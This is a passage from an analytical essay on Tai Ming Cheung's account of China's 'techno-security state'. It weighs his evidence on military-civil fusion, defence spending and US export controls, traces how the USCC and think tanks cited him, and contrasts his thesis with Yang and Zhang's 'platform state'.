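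These achievements are still original innovation, but of a particular kind. Physicists in North America had worked out how to send secret keys with quantum particles in the 1980s, and other countries had already brought rocks back from the near side of the Moon. Chinese scientists and engineers used known principles to build something nobody had built before. Their goal was clear from the start, though hard to reach. Mobilization seems to work well for this kind of innovation, which is more than the sceptics allow.

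Cheung thinks the military has gone further. In his 2025 report, he takes that September's parade in Beijing as proof that the defence industry is "decisively shifting" from advanced imitation to original innovation. The weapons on show included several new hypersonic anti-ship missiles, a vehicle-mounted laser and a large underwater drone. He attributes the range of new equipment directly to the close attention of Xi and his leadership team.

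A military parade is weak evidence of original innovation. Spectators can see that a missile exists, but not whether it works, how many the factories can make, or how much of the design is new. Cheung is more cautious about civilian science, where outsiders can check the results. China has more than doubled its number of large scientific facilities since 2010, to about 75, and now has more than any other country, but Cheung says only a small handful are world-class.

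## How has the book's idea figured in US–China technology debates?

Cheung thinks military-civil fusion is weaker than Washington believes, and he criticises American policy on that basis. The China Project reports that Donald Trump, in his first term, promoted the idea that fusion threatened the United States and its allies and ran through every part of Chinese society. Cheung blames this misconception for poor policy. He compares the export controls and severed ties that followed to "wielding a sledgehammer to fix an errant nail".

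Export controls stop companies from selling sensitive goods to buyers who might put them to military use. If military-civil fusion extended across China's whole economy, any Chinese customer could pass goods to the PLA, and Washington would have reason to restrict sales to nearly all Chinese customers. Broad restrictions make less sense if fusion is patchy, because they mostly affect companies with no military role and leave officials less time for those that have one.

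Cheung also doubts that the US government can keep up with the buyers it already restricts. The government publishes a list of Chinese institutions and individuals subject to strict controls, which he calls "a useful but reactive and limited defense". Those on the list are good at hiding their identities and finding other ways to get foreign technology. He still supports controls but wants them to be better targeted.

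American pressure can also make military-civil fusion harder to observe. The China Project claims that American measures drove the concealment since 2019, which is plausible because a company that advertises its part in fusion risks being blacklisted. In *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (2023), his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), Cheung noted that China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 no longer used the term. The plan still called for joint civilian and military development in space, biotechnology, AI and quantum technology. The USCC, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, dates the censorship to 2018 in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a section of its annual report, and thinks the motive was probably to avoid American restrictions. But China's leadership also did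 not publish its fusion strategy of March 2018, and it already classifies its weapons plans, so American pressure probably added to the secrecy more than it caused it.

Cheung's complaint about a sledgehammer is better read as a complaint about waste and poor aim. He cannot mean that it would have no effect, since he expects a thorough break in technological ties to endanger China's ambitions. He was also not judging the best-known American controls, because the book came out two months before the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

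The USCC gives reasons to worry about controls that are too narrow. International control regimes mostly cover existing military technologies, so they can miss commercial work that will matter to weapons later. Investors also bring management skills and business contacts, which no list of goods can cover. Each year more than 10,000 graduates of seven Chinese universities with close military ties, about 30 per cent of those who find jobs, go into defence research. The USCC finds that fusion has made rapid progress in military AI, but that state-owned arms companies monopolise defence contracts, with competitive bidding only for noncombat equipment such as logistics supplies. If fusion has gone much further in AI than in arms manufacturing, it makes sense to set controls field by field, which is close to what Cheung recommends.

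### How large is the techno-security state?

The China Project's figures of 3.5 per cent of GDP for China and 6 per cent for the United States are hard to compare with Cheung's estimate, in his 2022 interview, of less than 10 per cent for China.

The interview figure covers state funding, financial investment, the defence industry, and industries that do both civilian and military work, such as aviation, shipbuilding and space. Much of what those industries make is civilian (Chinese shipyards build far more cargo ships than warships), so Cheung's figure is best read as a ceiling. The China Project does not explain what the 3.5 per cent includes, but its reference to "finances" suggests that it counts money spent on the security effort and not the industries' whole output. Comparing China's "less than 10 per cent" with America's 6 per cent therefore does not show that the Chinese effort is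 larger.

The review at least presents the two figures as a pair. In 2021 China's GDP was about $18 trillion and America's about $23 trillion, so the percentages would come to a little over $600 billion for China and about $1.4 trillion for the United States. Chinese wages and prices are lower, so the gap in what the money buys is narrower.

Any estimate of China's spending on defence research involves guesswork, because the government does not publish it. In his testimony Cheung relied on a study by Sun Yutao and Cong Cao, who examined the accounts of 71 central government agencies for 2011. Those agencies accounted for 44 per cent of the central government's science spending. Eight security-related bodies, including the defence and state security ministries, disclosed nothing, so Cheung inferred that they had spent the other 56 per cent, about 110 billion yuan ($17 billion), equivalent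 to 18 per cent of the official defence budget. Chinese arms companies have also raised money from banks, bond investors and government-backed funds since the early 2010s, and any estimate depends heavily on how much of this money it includes.

Cheung also said that the rest of the Chinese economy does not threaten the United States or anyone else. His figure does not fully support that claim, because a commercial AI company may have no military customers this year and several the next. The figure is better evidence against the claim that the whole economy already serves the army.

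### A warning and a case for calm

Bitzinger took the book as a warning about a "potentially sinister national security state", and much in Cheung's writing supports that reading. In his symposium paper, Cheung says that Xi responded to the fate of the Soviet Union with ideological purification and "a repressive national security state". He writes that China's leaders see themselves in a zero-sum technological contest, and that the last stage of their military plan, due by 2050, would take China past the United States. Lindsay Morgan, who interviewed him for IGCC, wrote in summarising the book's conclusion that China is becoming "more capable, more confident, and more confrontational".

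Cheung told the USCC that some internal PLA writings suggest the United States became China's main "strategic opponent" in the 2000s, though he added that this did not mean "enemy". Taiwan has been the main geographical focus of Chinese military planning since the early 1990s.

Cheung's work can just as easily be used to argue for calm. He said in the interview that people should be careful not to overstress China as a "techno-security monster", and that the two countries had to find areas in which to cooperate. He also ridiculed the American "boogeyman" view of fusion. He uses the term "techno-security state" for the United States as well as China, so quoting only what he says about China turns his comparison into an accusation.

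Cheung thinks that each country's fears have increased the other's, though the American fears came later. He said China was not at the top of Washington's priorities when he began the book, about a decade before it came out. By 2017 the US National Security Strategy was emphasising competition between great powers, and he expected American defence budgets to rise.

The warning and the case for calm can both be accurate, because a country can have hostile aims and dangerous missiles even if its civilian companies contribute little to its weapons. But they support different policies. A reader alarmed by China's ambitions may want controls broad enough to slow its whole economy, while a reader persuaded that military-civil fusion is weak will want narrow ones. Cheung's advice favours narrow controls, although much of his evidence will appeal to readers who want broad ones.

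For example, in *China Commission Warns of China's Near Parity with US In Advanced Tech*, the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a trade group that campaigns for tariffs, quoted Cheung's testimony that Chinese weapons programmes are "amply resourced". The article mainly concludes that China is already surpassing the United States and that export restrictions are not working. Cheung did say that the programmes had ample money, but the article gives no sign that he also thinks Washington exaggerates.

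### Citations and resemblances

Cheung presented the idea to defence specialists in Japan, a US ally, about eight months before the book was published. He spoke in December 2021 at a symposium held by the National Institute for Defense Studies, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, and later updated his paper to mention the war in Ukraine.

The Washington launch took place on 19 October 2022, less than two weeks after the new chip controls. According to IGCC's *Book Launch—Innovate to Dominate* (2022), the venue was the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. The moderators were Phillip Saunders, who directs the National Defense University's centre on Chinese military affairs, and Joshua Marcuse, head of federal strategy for Google Cloud's public sector business. Cheung also gave a talk titled *China's Rise as a Techno-Security State* for Notre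 Dame's international security centre. These events are weak evidence that anyone adopted the book's ideas, and the institute that Cheung directs organized the launch.

The USCC provides much better evidence. When Cheung testified in April 2023, it published a witness biography, *Dr. Tai Ming Cheung* (2023), that named the book. Its annual report that November cites specific pages of the book in two footnotes, alongside work by other scholars. One footnote concerns the military guidelines that China adopted in 1993, which shifted its planning towards Taiwan without naming the United States as the likely opponent. The other lists the bodies through which Xi controls decisions about defence technology, including the group in charge of the secretive 995 programme.

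The USCC used the book as a reference work, which is also how The China Project recommends it. The footnotes that cite it concern Chinese strategy and institutions, and don't depend on the concept of a techno-security state. The USCC paid more attention to Cheung's testimony. It credits him with the explanation that China has advanced so fast because of steady policy support and ample funding, and relies on him for the likely contents of classified weapons plans.

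The USCC's recommendations only partly match Cheung's advice. It asked Congress to consider a single licensing system for civilian and military exports, and to give the government more power to review investments in American companies that could help rivals become self-sufficient. It also asked for an audit of whether the new chip controls worked. It concluded that tighter controls were unlikely to affect Chinese innovation in missiles and space. The audit would be consistent with Cheung's criticism of blunt measures, but the USCC does not attribute any of these proposals to his book.

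Think tanks have made more use of Cheung's other work. In their 2026 RAND study, DiPippo and colleagues describe a Chinese industrial policy that has become more centralized and more closely tied to security, which is very close to his thesis. But they cite his 2025 report and a 2016 study he co-wrote for the USCC rather than the book, and they trace their own term, "techno-industrial policy", to a 2013 paper by Chen Ling and Barry Naughton. Their citations, like Kennedy's thanks to Cheung, show that specialists consult him, but they are weaker evidence of the book's influence.

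Other writers use similar language without appearing to draw on his work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) that the party-state has made technology security part of its national security framework. A columnist for India's Hindustan Times came even closer to his wording in *Beijing's tech strategy is a national security project* (March 2026), writing that China was becoming "what can best be described as a 'tech-security State'". The columnist cited the Chinese government's annual work report, interpreting it as treating development and security as a single policy.

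Xi's national security doctrine has included science and technology security since 2014, and anyone who reads Chinese official documents could arrive at much the same wording. The columnist may have borrowed the phrase from Cheung, but the resemblance isn't enough to show it.

None of this shows that the book changed American policy. The Pentagon's funding suggests that officials were interested in the subject, but not that they acted on what Cheung told them.

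### The "platform state"

A competing description appeared the day after the Indian column. In *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* (2026), a Project Syndicate essay, Alex Yang of London Business School and Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California compare the Chinese state to a company such as Apple, which builds a platform and sets the rules while other firms compete on it. They reject the common view that Chinese innovation is entirely planned from above. The state chooses a direction, opens zones for experiments, coordinates technical standards and helps new products find buyers, and private companies then compete for the market.

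Yang and Zhang argue that individual firms' profits are a poor measure of success in this system. Many Chinese solar companies are struggling, yet China controls more than 80 per cent of the solar-panel supply chain, and the country as a whole gains from lower costs and faster learning. Robotaxis are another example. Baidu received the first permits for fully driverless commercial services in 2022, and within three years Chinese companies were operating in more than 20 Chinese cities, as well as in the Middle East and Europe. Every journey produces data that can improve the next generation of vehicles.

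Yang and Zhang do not mention Cheung, and the view they mainly criticise is cruder than his. They write mostly about commercial products, which his thesis does not cover. The platform they describe is quite like his "steered interdependence", but he saw this looser style of state direction as a tentative experiment, while they put it at the centre of their account of the Chinese system.

The two ideas overlap most in robots, drones and AI, which have both commercial and military uses. China has restricted the export of data from cars, and Yang and Zhang say it increasingly treats such data as a strategic national asset. The rules have delayed Tesla's driver-assistance system in China. A platform that shuts out foreign rivals begins to look like part of a techno-security state. Yang and Zhang have since developed their idea in further essays and on the Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*.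 On the podcast, they discussed China's own "small yard and high fence", a phrase American officials had used for narrow but strict technology controls.

Cheung differs from Yang and Zhang more on policy than on description. He worries about strategic technology and wants the United States to target its export controls better and repair its own defence procurement. Yang and Zhang accept that the United States is often better at breakthroughs and may keep its lead if artificial general intelligence is what matters most. They fear that it will build the most advanced models and still lose to a country that uses cheaper ones throughout its industry, which better export controls would do little to prevent.
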